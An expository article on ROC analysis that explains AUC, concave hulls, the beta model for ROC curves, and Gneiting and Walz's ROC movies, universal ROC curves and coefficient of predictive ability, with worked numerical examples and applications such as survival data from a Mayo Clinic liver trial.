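# Gneiting and Walz on ROC movies, universal ROC curves and the coefficient of predictive ability

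## ROC curves, AUC and the restriction to yes-or-no outcomes

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph that shows how well a number separates cases in which an event happens from cases in which it does not. For example, the number might be the level of a marker in the blood and the event survival past four years, or the number might be a rainfall forecast and the event heavy rain. ROC curves come from signal processing and psychology and became popular in the 1980s. They are now a standard tool in medicine, meteorology and machine learning, where they are usually reported with a one-number summary, the area under the curve (AUC). Both the curve and AUC require a yes-or-no outcome, but many outcomes that people want to predict, such as days of survival or millimetres of rain, are quantities.

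In *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, Gneiting and Walz (2021) set out to remove this restriction. They wanted tools that work for any outcome with an order from low to high and that reduce to the ordinary ROC curve and AUC when the outcome has only two values. They propose the ROC movie, the universal ROC curve and the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA), which all combine the ROC curves for many yes-or-no versions of one outcome. A companion paper, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2021), covers the theory of the ordinary curve.

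Tilmann Gneiting is a statistician at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Eva-Maria Walz has worked at both institutions, as did Peter Vogel before he moved to the pharmaceutical company CSL Behring. Gneiting's paper with Vogel appeared as a preprint in September 2018, and his paper with Walz in December 2019. The journal *Machine Learning* accepted both on 24 October 2021 and printed them in 2022.

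### From a cut-off to a curve

ROC analysis uses data on a feature and an outcome for each case. The feature is a number whose ability to predict the outcome is being assessed, such as a marker, a score, a forecast or the output of a model. In the classical setting, the outcome is 1 if the event happened (a positive case) and 0 if it did not (a negative case). By convention, higher feature values indicate that the event is more likely. If lower values indicate this instead, analysts first flip the feature's sign.

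A feature can be turned into a yes-or-no prediction by choosing a cut-off and predicting the event whenever the feature exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of positive cases above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative cases above it. Other fields call the hit rate sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate the false positive rate or one minus the specificity. Gneiting and Walz once write "false negative rate" for the false alarm rate, but their formula makes clear that this is a slip. A low cut-off catches nearly every positive case but also produces many false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves through all values.

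A data set of five cases is enough to see all of this, and it will serve for the later calculations too.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The outcome has three levels, so ROC analysis cannot start until somebody binarizes it, that is, turns it into yes or no by asking whether it reaches a threshold. (Here "threshold" always refers to the outcome and "cut-off" to the feature.) Take "outcome at least 2" as the event. Cases D and E are then positive and A, B and C negative, and the cut-offs give these rates:

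| Cut-off | Cases above it | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B, C, D, E | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | C, D, E | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | C, E | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | E | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

Straight lines between neighbouring points complete the curve. Gneiting and Vogel defend these lines on practical grounds, because a user who picks at random between two cut-offs gets, on average, the rates of a point on the line between them. In the example, the curve rises from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2), runs right to (1/3, 1/2), rises to (1/3, 1) and runs right to (1, 1). The area below it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

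### Why the area is a probability

The same AUC can be found by counting pairs, without using the curve. Pairing each positive case with each negative case gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction of them in which the positive case has the higher feature value. Case E, with feature value 5, is higher than A, B and C. Case D, with value 3, is higher than A and B but lower than C, which has value 4. The fraction is therefore 5/6.

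Without ties, AUC equals the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher feature value, because of how the curve is drawn. As the cut-off falls from the top of the scale, the curve steps up each time it passes a positive case and steps right, by one over the number of negative cases, each time it passes a negative case. The height of the curve during a step to the right is the share of positive cases with a higher feature value than that negative case. The area under the step is therefore the number of those positive cases divided by the number of all pairs, and these areas add up to AUC. A positive and a negative case with the same feature value produce a diagonal step, which leaves half of the corresponding rectangle under the curve, so a tie counts one half. If case C had feature 3 instead of 4, AUC would be 5.5/6, or 11/12.

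Let $P$ be the number of positive cases and $N$ the number of negative ones. Among the $PN$ pairs, let $W$ be the number in which the positive case has the higher feature value, and $T$ the number in which the two values are tied. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{W + T/2}{PN}.$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case has a higher feature value than a randomly drawn negative one, with an allowance for ties. A pair of cases is concordant if the feature and the outcome put them in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders, so AUC is the probability of concordance with the same allowance. It is also a rescaled form of Somers' D, an older measure from social science that subtracts the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant ones and divides by the total number of pairs. Here D is (5 − 1)/6 = 2/3, and AUC is (D + 1)/2 = 5/6.

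A feature that orders every pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and one with no relation to the outcome has an AUC of about 1/2.

### One feature, two grades

If the event is instead "outcome at least 3", only E is positive. Its feature value is higher than those of the four negatives, so AUC is 1. Gneiting and Vogel proposed labels for ranges of AUC in their 2018 preprint. On their scale, the first result, 0.83, is "substantial" and the second is "nearly perfect". The two calculations use the same feature and outcomes and differ only in the analyst's choice of threshold.

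The original outcomes contain seven pairs of cases with different values. The threshold at 2 puts D and E in the same group, which removes one of those pairs. The threshold at 3 groups D with A, B and C, which removes three. One of those three is the pair C and D, the only one the feature ranks incorrectly, so the feature gets a perfect score at this threshold.

A hundred cases with a hundred different outcomes form 4,950 pairs. Splitting the outcomes in the middle leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs whose outcomes still differ, and singling out the top tenth leaves 10 × 90 = 900. Altman and Royston (2006) write in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a variable at the median reduces statistical power, the chance that a study detects a relation that exists, by as much as throwing away a third of the data would. They were mainly discussing predictors, but correlation is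 symmetric in its two variables, so in a simple test of correlation the loss is the same when the outcome is split instead. They also object that a split treats two people just either side of the threshold as very different, and two people far apart on the same side as identical.

The other problem is that someone has to choose the threshold. Altman and Royston are most critical of analysts who try several and keep the most convincing one, since this exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes a spurious finding likely. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* also lists cutoffs chosen after looking at the data as a source of bias. But even a threshold chosen honestly in advance can decide the result, as an example in Gneiting and Walz suggests. They used data on 161 patients from a Mayo Clinic trial on primary biliary cirrhosis, a fatal liver disease, to compare how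 well two blood markers, albumin and bilirubin, predicted survival. When the event was survival past 1,462 days (the recorded survival time closest to four years), bilirubin had the higher AUC, 0.77 against 0.73. But albumin had the higher CPA, a measure that takes in every possible threshold, by 0.73 to 0.71. (The paper's text gives bilirubin's CPA as 0.77, but its figure gives 0.71, and only 0.71 fits the paper's remark that the ranking reverses.) Differences this small among 161 patients do not establish which marker is better, but a conclusion in favor of bilirubin would have depended on the choice of four years.

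Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found a more drastic reversal. They compared several measures of how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using GPT-3.5-turbo and 11,322 questions from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. A good measure should be high when the answer is poor. They scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer, and to compute AUC they had to set a threshold score above which an answer counted as correct. One of the simplest measures, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer, looked worse than the others when the threshold was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8. Huang and colleagues saw no principled way to choose between the thresholds.

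Some thresholds have a practical basis. Water freezes at zero degrees Celsius, so a grower who fears frost wants to know how well a forecast separates nights below zero from the rest. Gneiting and Walz recommend looking at the individual ROC curve in such cases. They object to the many studies that set a threshold only because the method requires one.

### Potential and actual predictive ability

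The feature values affect AUC only through their order. Cubing the features in the five-case data gives 1, 8, 64, 27 and 125. A cut-off of 27 now has the same cases above it as a cut-off of 3 had before, so the hit rate and false alarm rate are the same. This is true of every other cut-off too, so the ROC curve doesn't change. The same holds for any strictly increasing change of the feature, meaning one that keeps the values in the same order, such as taking logarithms, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit or adding a constant.

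This invariance allows a fair comparison between features on unrelated scales, but it also limits what AUC can measure. Suppose that the temperatures on five days are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 degrees, and that a forecast is always ten degrees too warm: 22, 25, 28, 31 and 34. The forecast orders the days perfectly, so its AUC is 1 for the event "at least 18 degrees" and for every other threshold that splits the days. But someone who took the forecast at face value would expect at least 18 degrees on all five days and be wrong on two. The ROC curve does not show this error because it covers every cut-off, including 25 degrees, and the event occurs on exactly the days with forecasts above 25.

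The warm forecast does poorly on mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Its mean squared error is 100, compared with 18 for a constant forecast of 18 degrees, even though the constant forecast does not distinguish between days and has an AUC of 1/2. Gneiting and Walz therefore describe AUC as a measure of *potential* predictive ability, or discrimination, which is how well the feature orders the outcomes, whatever its scale. Assessing *actual* predictive ability, the value of the forecast as issued, requires other measures.

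Probability forecasts are usually evaluated with a proper scoring rule, a score under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. One example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 1 or 0. If a forecaster announces a 90 per cent chance of rain before every wet day and 80 per cent before every dry one, the AUC is 1. But if half the days are wet, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.64)/2 = 0.325, worse than the 0.25 of someone who says 50 per cent every day. The forecaster scores badly because of poor calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It never rains after a forecast of 80 per cent. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore recommend showing three graphs side by side: a reliability diagram for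 calibration, the ROC curve for discrimination and a Murphy diagram for overall performance. The area under a curve in the Murphy diagram equals the mean Brier score.

Forecasters disagree about how much it matters that the ROC curve ignores calibration. Glahn (2004), in a review of a handbook on forecast verification, called it a major deficiency that poorly calibrated forecasts may look as good as well-calibrated ones, and complained that people tend to dismiss the problem by advising recalibration. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, defend that advice, arguing that discrimination comes first because calibration can be repaired later, whereas recalibration cannot fix a feature that puts the cases in the wrong order. The warm forecast is easy to correct by subtracting ten, but knowing how much to subtract requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes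 and some assurance that the error will stay the same. A researcher screening markers for a later model usually has such a record, so AUC measures the right thing for that purpose, but someone who has only tomorrow's forecast needs it to be right without adjustment.

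## Which curves are ROC curves, and the beta model for fitting them

An ROC curve never falls on its way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because lowering the cut-off can only add cases above it. Gneiting and Vogel prove that, conversely, every nondecreasing curve between those two points is the ROC curve of some feature. Such curves correspond one to one to the probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, so each of the many existing families of these distributions can serve as a model for ROC curves.

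### From curve to distribution and back

The distribution behind an ROC curve is that of the positive cases' placement values. The placement value of a positive case is the share of negative cases with a higher feature value. Ghosal and Chen (2024) use this distribution to build their own models in *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*. In the five-case data, with "outcome at least 2" as the event, E has placement value 0 because no negative case exceeds it, and D has 1/3 because one of the three negative cases, C, exceeds it. The cumulative distribution function gives, for each number p, the share of placement values at or below p. It jumps to 1/2 at 0 and to 1 at 1/3. With vertical lines drawn in at the jumps, it is the ROC curve found earlier. AUC is one minus the average placement value, which is 1/6 here, so AUC is 5/6.

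Conversely, every nondecreasing curve R is the ROC curve of some feature. To construct one, let the feature values of the negative cases be uniform between 0 and 1, so that a share 1 − s of them exceeds any cut-off s. Let the positive cases be distributed so that a share R(1 − s) of them exceeds s. The cut-off s then has false alarm rate 1 − s and hit rate R(1 − s), so it gives a point on the curve, and moving s from 1 to 0 traces all of it. If R(p) = √p, for example, a quarter of the negatives and half of the positives exceed the cut-off 0.75.

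Many other pairs of distributions give the same ROC curve, since any strictly increasing transformation of the feature leaves the curve unchanged. But the curve, the overall distribution of the feature and the share of positive cases together determine the joint distribution of feature and outcome.

Analysts had usually chosen one distribution of the feature for the positives and another for the negatives, then derived the ROC curve from the two. Gneiting and Vogel propose fitting the curve directly, without choosing these distributions first. Others had suggested this before, as Gneiting and Vogel acknowledge in their preprint, but without a theorem to support it. The theorem also implies that an average of ROC curves is itself an ROC curve, a fact the universal ROC curve relies on.

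### Why concavity matters

A feature should be used with a single cut-off only if its ROC curve is concave, meaning that the curve's slope never increases from left to right.

Take a feature with smooth distributions, with density $f_1$ among the positive cases and $f_0$ among the negative ones. Lowering the cut-off slightly at the value x raises the hit rate in proportion to $f_1(x)$ and the false alarm rate in proportion to $f_0(x)$. The slope of the curve at that point is therefore the likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$. Points further right belong to lower feature values, so the curve is concave if, and only if, the likelihood ratio never falls as the feature rises. The likelihood ratio in turn fixes the probability c(x) of the event at feature value x, through

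$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of positive and negative cases. Concavity is thus equivalent to an event probability that never falls as the feature rises. Anyone who predicts the event above a cut-off and no event below it takes this for granted. The equivalence also holds for features with separate values, which includes every finite data set. For the proof, Gneiting and Vogel rely on a more general result by Mösching and Dümbgen in *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020).

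Real data hardly ever satisfy the condition, if only because of chance. The preprint has an example with twelve observations at seven feature values:

| Feature value, from lowest | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of events | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Share after pooling | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

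The last row comes from the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Wherever the share of events falls from one value to the next, the algorithm merges the two groups and assigns their joint share to both. It repeats this until no share is lower than the one before. Here the share drops from 1 to 0 between the second and third values. Merging them gives one event in three cases, or 1/3. The fourth value's share is also 1/3, so no drop remains and the algorithm stops.

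Using the pooled shares as the feature gives an ROC curve with corners at (0, 1/3), (1/6, 2/3) and (5/6, 1). This is the concave hull of the original curve, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. AUC rises from 28/36 to 29/36. The positive case at the second value ranked below four negative cases and now ties with them, which adds 2/36, while the one at the fourth value ranked above two negative cases and now ties with them, which subtracts 1/36.

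Dimitriadis and Gneiting strongly recommend showing the hull in place of the raw curve. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, agree because the hull is the best curve a user can reach by choosing at random between cut-offs. They rank one weather forecast above another only if its hull is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. The hull somewhat overstates the feature's performance, because the algorithm uses the same outcomes as the evaluation. Even a feature with no relation to the outcome gets a hull on or above the diagonal, and so an AUC of at least 1/2. But *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) proves that if the true curve is concave, the hull is never further from it than the raw curve is, at least in the distance used there.

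Researchers agree less about forcing every model to be concave. Gneiting and Vogel quote Pesce and colleagues, who wrote in 2010 that direct use of a feature with a non-concave curve "must be considered irrational". Omar and Ivrissimtzis (2019), in *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers*, choose not to impose this constraint. They studied programs that tell live faces from photographs of faces, and note that the curves of such classifiers quite often dip below the diagonal near the ends. In their data, the fitted curve of a logistic regression tested on unfamiliar people did so on two of four test sets. They wanted to know how a classifier behaves at extreme cut-offs, and using a concave hull would hide that behaviour. The case for concavity is stronger when ROC curves are used, as they usually are, to assess how much a feature could contribute to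 prediction.

### The binormal model and its hooks

The most common model for ROC curves, the binormal model, assumes that the feature has a normal distribution among the positive cases and another among the negative ones. With means $\mu_1 \ge \mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the curve is

$$R(p) = \Phi\left(\mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_1}, \quad \sigma = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1},$$

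where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The area under it is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$.

This curve is concave only if the two standard deviations are equal. If the positive cases are more spread out, a larger share of the positives than of the negatives lies below any low enough cut-off, however much higher the positives are on average. The hit rate is then smaller than the false alarm rate, so the curve is below the diagonal, which is impossible for a concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the negatives are more spread out, the curve is below the diagonal at high cut-offs instead. This argument does not depend on the normal distribution. Gneiting and Vogel prove that unequal spreads break concavity whenever the two distributions are shifted and stretched copies of one shape that covers the whole real line.

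Ghosal and Chen give the example of CA19-9, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer. Its logarithm averaged 2.47 among 51 people without the cancer (standard deviation 0.87) and 5.42 among 90 patients with it (standard deviation 2.34). Normal distributions with these values put about 1 per cent of the patients below zero but only 0.2 per cent of the others. Under this model, a very low reading would be a sign of cancer, and the ROC curve has a small hook below the diagonal at false alarm rates above about 0.98.

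Setting σ = 1 removes the hook, but leaves a one-parameter model whose curves are all symmetric about the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Some earlier concave models use pairs of gamma or beta distributions with shared parameters, while the "proper" binormal model replaces the feature by its likelihood ratio, which changes the order of the cases. These models can fail badly when their assumptions are wrong. When Ghosal and Chen simulated data from a gamma model with a true AUC of 0.774, the proper binormal model gave 0.864 on average.

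### The beta model

Gneiting and Vogel's own proposal follows from their theorem. Beta distributions are a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, so their distribution functions can serve as ROC curves:

$$R(p) = B(p;\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\int_0^p q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}\,dq}, \qquad \alpha,\beta>0.$$

The mean of a beta distribution is α/(α + β), and AUC is one minus the mean placement value, so AUC is β/(α + β). When β = 1, the curve is $p^\alpha$, a one-parameter "power model" that dates from the 1960s.

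According to the paper, the curve is concave if α is at most 1 and β is at least 2 − α. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The slope of the curve at q increases or decreases according to the sign of α − 1 + (2 − α − β)q, so the curve is concave if this expression is never positive. Because it is linear in q, it is enough to check q = 0 and q = 1, which gives α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 1. The curve √p, with α = 1/2 and β = 1, is concave but fails the published condition. The preprint mistakenly states the condition as "if and only if". The journal version drops the "only if", but its concave fits still appear to use the stricter limit, which affects the results below.

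A two-parameter beta curve will not fit every data set well, but Gneiting and Vogel show that weighted averages of beta curves can approximate, as closely as desired, any ROC curve that arises from smooth distributions and has bounded slope. Their proof uses Bernstein polynomials, and *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering* (2022) uses these polynomials to estimate concave ROC curves without assuming a fixed parametric form.

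### Fitting a curve and testing the fit

Gneiting and Vogel use minimum distance estimation, which chooses the parameter pair that minimizes the distance between the model curve and the empirical curve. This distance is the square root of the average squared vertical gap between the curves over all false alarm rates. A distance of 0.04 means that the fitted hit rate typically differs from the empirical hit rate by about four percentage points.

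For continuous features and smooth curves, they prove that the estimate $\hat\theta_n$ from n cases is approximately normal around the true value $\theta_0$ in large samples:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_0) \to \mathcal{N}\left(0,\,C^{-1}AC^{-1}\right).$$

The matrix C measures how strongly the curve responds to each parameter, and A also includes the sampling noise in the empirical curve. Analysts can calculate both from the fitted model and use them to get confidence intervals for the parameters and for AUC.

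A best fit may still be a bad fit, so the paper adds a test that works for any parametric model:

1. Fit the model to the data and record the distance between the fitted and the empirical curve.
2. Simulate a new data set from the fitted model, with the same numbers of positive and negative cases.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and record the distance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M simulated distances. The p-value is the number of them at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by M + 1.

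Gneiting and Vogel used M = 999 simulated data sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which occurs when none of them fits as badly as the real data.

### Four data sets

The paper applies both models to four data sets: an antigen ratio used to predict prostate cancer, a machine-learning score used to predict which coreceptor HIV uses to enter cells, the blood marker S100β used to predict a clinical outcome, and forecast probabilities of rain in the West Sahel. Each entry gives the distance, with the p-value in brackets.

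| Data | Cases | Binormal | Binormal, σ = 1 | Beta | Beta, α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 2 − α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 116 | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.056 (0.125) | 0.042 (0.121) | 0.045 (0.212) |
| HIV coreceptor | 3,450 | 0.019 (0.001) | 0.039 (0.001) | 0.023 (0.001) | 0.025 (0.001) |
| S100β | 113 | 0.033 (0.593) | 0.060 (0.114) | 0.032 (0.625) | 0.050 (0.203) |
| West Sahel rain | 5,449 | 0.008 (0.031) | 0.031 (0.001) | 0.006 (0.157) | 0.006 (0.157) |

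Without the constraint, the two models fit about equally well. The beta model is closer in three cases, by 0.001 or 0.002, and the binormal model is closer for the HIV data, by 0.004. The beta model succeeds most clearly on the rainfall data, where the test rejects both forms of the binormal model at the 5 per cent level but does not reject the beta model. The beta estimates for these data, α = 0.79 and β = 2.57, give a concave curve with an AUC of about 0.76. For the HIV data, the test rejects every model, although a typical error of two percentage points may be small enough for many purposes. The test rejects no model for the two small data sets, but this is weak evidence in favour of any model because there are barely more than a hundred cases.

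Under the concavity constraint, the beta model is closer to the data than the binormal model in all four cases, and the unnecessarily strict condition makes its advantage look smaller than it is. The unrestricted estimates for prostate cancer (α = 0.34, β = 1.32) and HIV (0.15, 1.44) are already concave, so the distances in the last column should be 0.042 and 0.023. For S100β, the unrestricted estimate (0.36, 0.96) is almost concave. The concave curve $p^{0.375}$ is within about 0.004 of it, and therefore within about 0.036 of the data, compared with the reported 0.050. The concave beta model has two free parameters and the concave binormal model has one, so some advantage is to be expected, but $p^{0.375}$ comes from a family with only one parameter and is still closer to the data than the binormal fit, at 0.060. The paper does not compare the beta model with other concave models, such as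 the proper binormal, so its results do not show which is best.

The preprint extends the model for two of the data sets. In the S100β data, the empirical curve starts with a vertical stretch because some patients with the outcome had higher readings than anyone without it. Adding a parameter for the height of that stretch, estimated at 0.24, reduced the distance between the fitted and empirical curves from 0.050 to 0.029. Gneiting and Vogel advise using such extensions only where knowledge of the subject supports them, since a straight stretch may mean that extreme readings are enough to determine the diagnosis, or it may be due to chance in a small sample.

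The preprint compares rain forecasts for the West Sahel and the East Sahel. In tests based on the beta model, the difference in AUC is not significant (p = 0.633), but the difference between the whole curves is (p = 0.015), so forecasts with similar AUCs may still differ in where they make their errors. A test of the curves that assumes no model gives weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.089), and the beta model fits the East Sahel only marginally (p = 0.057).

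## ROC movies, the universal ROC curve and CPA

Gneiting and Walz use every threshold on the outcome that splits the cases differently, rather than choosing one. If the outcome takes m distinct values, there are m − 1 ways to split the cases into a low group and a high group without separating equal outcomes. Each split has its own ROC curve, and the ROC movie shows these curves in order as the threshold rises. The universal ROC (UROC) curve is a weighted average of them, and the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA) is the area under the UROC curve. A yes-or-no outcome allows only one split, so the movie has a single frame and CPA equals AUC.

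Part of this idea dates from 1999, when researchers in survival analysis began drawing separate ROC curves for survival past different times, such as 40, 60 and 100 months, but they had no good way to combine the curves. *ROC movies* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019), an early version of the paper, quotes Heagerty and Zheng's 2005 remark that nobody had proposed a meaningful way to average the AUCs for different times. It also quotes Hernández-Orallo, who in 2013 questioned whether anyone could find a similar graph for numerical outcomes. *Statistical methods for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes* (Walz, 2024) traces the new tools to a 2018 master's thesis. Gneiting, Vogel and Walz presented them at a workshop in Reading in April 2019, when CPA was still called the "Area Under the ROC Movie".

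### The weights

A class consists of all cases that share one outcome value, and classes are numbered from the lowest value up. Let $n_i$ be the number of cases in class i. Frame c of the movie treats classes 1 to c as negative and the rest as positive, and its weight is

$$w_c = \frac{(n_1+\dots+n_c)\,(n_{c+1}+\dots+n_m)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}(n_1+\dots+n_k)\,(n_{k+1}+\dots+n_m)}.$$

The numerator is the number of cases below the threshold times the number at or above it, which is the number of pairs that the threshold separates. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

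In the five-case data, three cases have outcome 1, one has outcome 2 and one has outcome 3. The threshold at 2 separates 3 × 2 = 6 pairs and the threshold at 3 separates 4 × 1 = 4, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The two AUCs were 5/6 and 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{CPA} = 0.6\times\tfrac{5}{6} + 0.4\times 1 = 0.9.$$

The UROC curve is the weighted average of the frames' hit rates at each false alarm rate. At false alarm rates below 1/3, the two hit rates are 1/2 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.7. From 1/3 onwards, both are 1. The area under this curve is 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 0.9.

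The average is an ROC curve, but it is harder to use than an ordinary one. A false alarm rate of 10 per cent refers to a different group of negative cases in each frame, and usually to a different cut-off on the feature. A user therefore has to go back to a single frame, rather than a point on the UROC curve, to see what a particular cut-off would achieve.

The weights depend only on the outcomes, so two markers measured on the same patients get the same weights. Any difference between their CPAs must come from how they order the patients.

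### A weighted share of pairs

CPA can also be found by counting pairs, as AUC can. The AUC of a frame is the number of concordant pairs that its threshold separates, divided by the number of all pairs that it separates. Multiplying by the weight cancels this division, so CPA adds up the concordant pairs over all frames and divides by the total number of separated pairs. A pair from classes i and j, with i below j, is separated by j − i thresholds and so enters the sum j − i times. If $C_{ij}$ is the number of concordant pairs between the two classes, with ties in the feature counting one half, then

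$$\mathrm{CPA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(j-i)\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}(j-i)\,n_i n_j}.$$

Case E in the example is two classes above A, B and C, so its three pairs with them count 2 each. D is one class above A, B and C and one class below E, so its four pairs count 1 each. The total is 10. The feature gets only the pair C and D wrong, which leaves 9 out of 10.

Gneiting and Walz argue that ranking two very different outcomes correctly usually matters more in practice than ranking two similar ones correctly. The C index, an older measure, counts all pairs equally. CPA measures the difference between outcomes in classes, not in days or millimetres. If nobody in a study died between day 1,000 and day 3,000, patients who died on those two days are in neighbouring classes, and ranking them in the wrong order lowers CPA no more than doing so for patients who died on days 100 and 101. This limitation follows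 from requiring the measure to stay the same under any strictly increasing change of the outcome, such as taking the logarithm of survival time.

### Why not weight every threshold equally?

A plain average of the AUCs would be simpler, and Waegeman and colleagues had proposed one in 2008. Gneiting and Walz reject it because of what happens when no two cases share a feature value or an outcome value. The feature and the outcome are then on an equal footing, and Gneiting and Walz consider it essential that swapping them leaves the measure unchanged. A plain average fails this test, as four cases are enough to show:

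| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The three thresholds separate 3, 4 and 3 pairs, so the CPA weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| | AUC, lowest threshold | AUC, middle | AUC, highest | Equal weights | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature predicts outcome | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Outcome predicts feature | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The example comes from a footnote in the paper, which lists the two sets of AUCs the other way round, but this does not affect the conclusion.

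These are the only weights that make a weighted average of AUCs symmetric for untied data. When the roles are swapped, the first two AUCs change by 1/3 and 1/4 in opposite directions, so the results agree only if the first two weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Placing the same three-case mix-up further along a longer list fixes the ratio of each weight to the next in the same way, and each ratio matches that of the numbers of separated pairs. Someone interested only in predicting the outcome from the feature might not care about symmetry, but would then need another reason for choosing a set of weights.

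The same weights connect CPA to Spearman's rho, one of the two classical rank correlations. Spearman's rho compares each case's rank on the feature with its rank on the outcome. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case i, then for n untied cases

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{CPA} = \frac{\rho+1}{2}.$$

The rank differences in the four-case example are 1, 1, −2 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4 and CPA is 0.7, as before. If only the feature has ties, the formula still holds when rho is averaged over all ways of breaking them.

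For untied data, CPA contains no information that Spearman's rho lacks. The new part is the connection to ROC curves. Rho, suitably rescaled, is a weighted average of AUCs, and an analyst can look at the individual curves behind that average. For a sense of scale, when feature and outcome are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, CPA is 0.60, 0.74 or 0.89.

For outcomes that vary continuously, the average becomes an integral,

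$$\mathrm{CPA} = 6\int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\,d\alpha,$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha$ belongs to the threshold with a share α of the outcomes below it. Gneiting and Walz derived this formula only informally, and Walz and colleagues later proved it. The factor α(1 − α) is largest at the median and falls to zero at both ends. Thresholds between the lower and upper quartiles carry 69 per cent of the weight, while those in the top tenth of the outcomes carry about 3 per cent. A feature could therefore do badly at picking out the most extreme cases and still have a high CPA. Somebody who wants warnings of rare floods should look at the last frames of the movie instead.

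CPA is no longer symmetric when outcomes are tied. In the five-case data, using the outcome to predict the feature gives a CPA of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Gneiting and Walz intend this asymmetry, because a feature with five values can order three outcomes but an outcome with three values cannot order five different feature values.

### Computing CPA

A third form of CPA makes it quick to compute. Write cl(y) for the class number of the outcome and rk for the mid rank, which gives tied values the average of the positions they occupy. Then

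$$\mathrm{CPA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{cl}(y),\mathrm{rk}(x))}{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{cl}(y),\mathrm{rk}(y))}+1\right).$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the feature's ranks rise with the class of the outcome. The covariance in the denominator is the value that the outcome reaches as a predictor of itself. In the five-case data, a perfect feature without unnecessary ties would reach the same value. The ratio in these data is 4/5, so CPA is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9.

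Most of the computation is sorting the two lists, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n cases. For 20 million cases, that is roughly half a billion steps, whereas checking every pair would mean about 200 trillion comparisons. Walz's R package *uroc* computes CPA and draws the ROC movie and the UROC curve.

### Survival in the Mayo Clinic trial

Data from a liver-disease trial illustrate what the ROC movie adds to a single ROC curve. The trial ran from 1974 to 1984 and compared the drug D-penicillamine with a placebo. Earlier analyses had found no effect of the drug, so Gneiting and Walz pooled the two groups. They reversed the sign of bilirubin because low levels point to longer survival. The 161 patients had 156 distinct survival times, so the movie has 155 frames.

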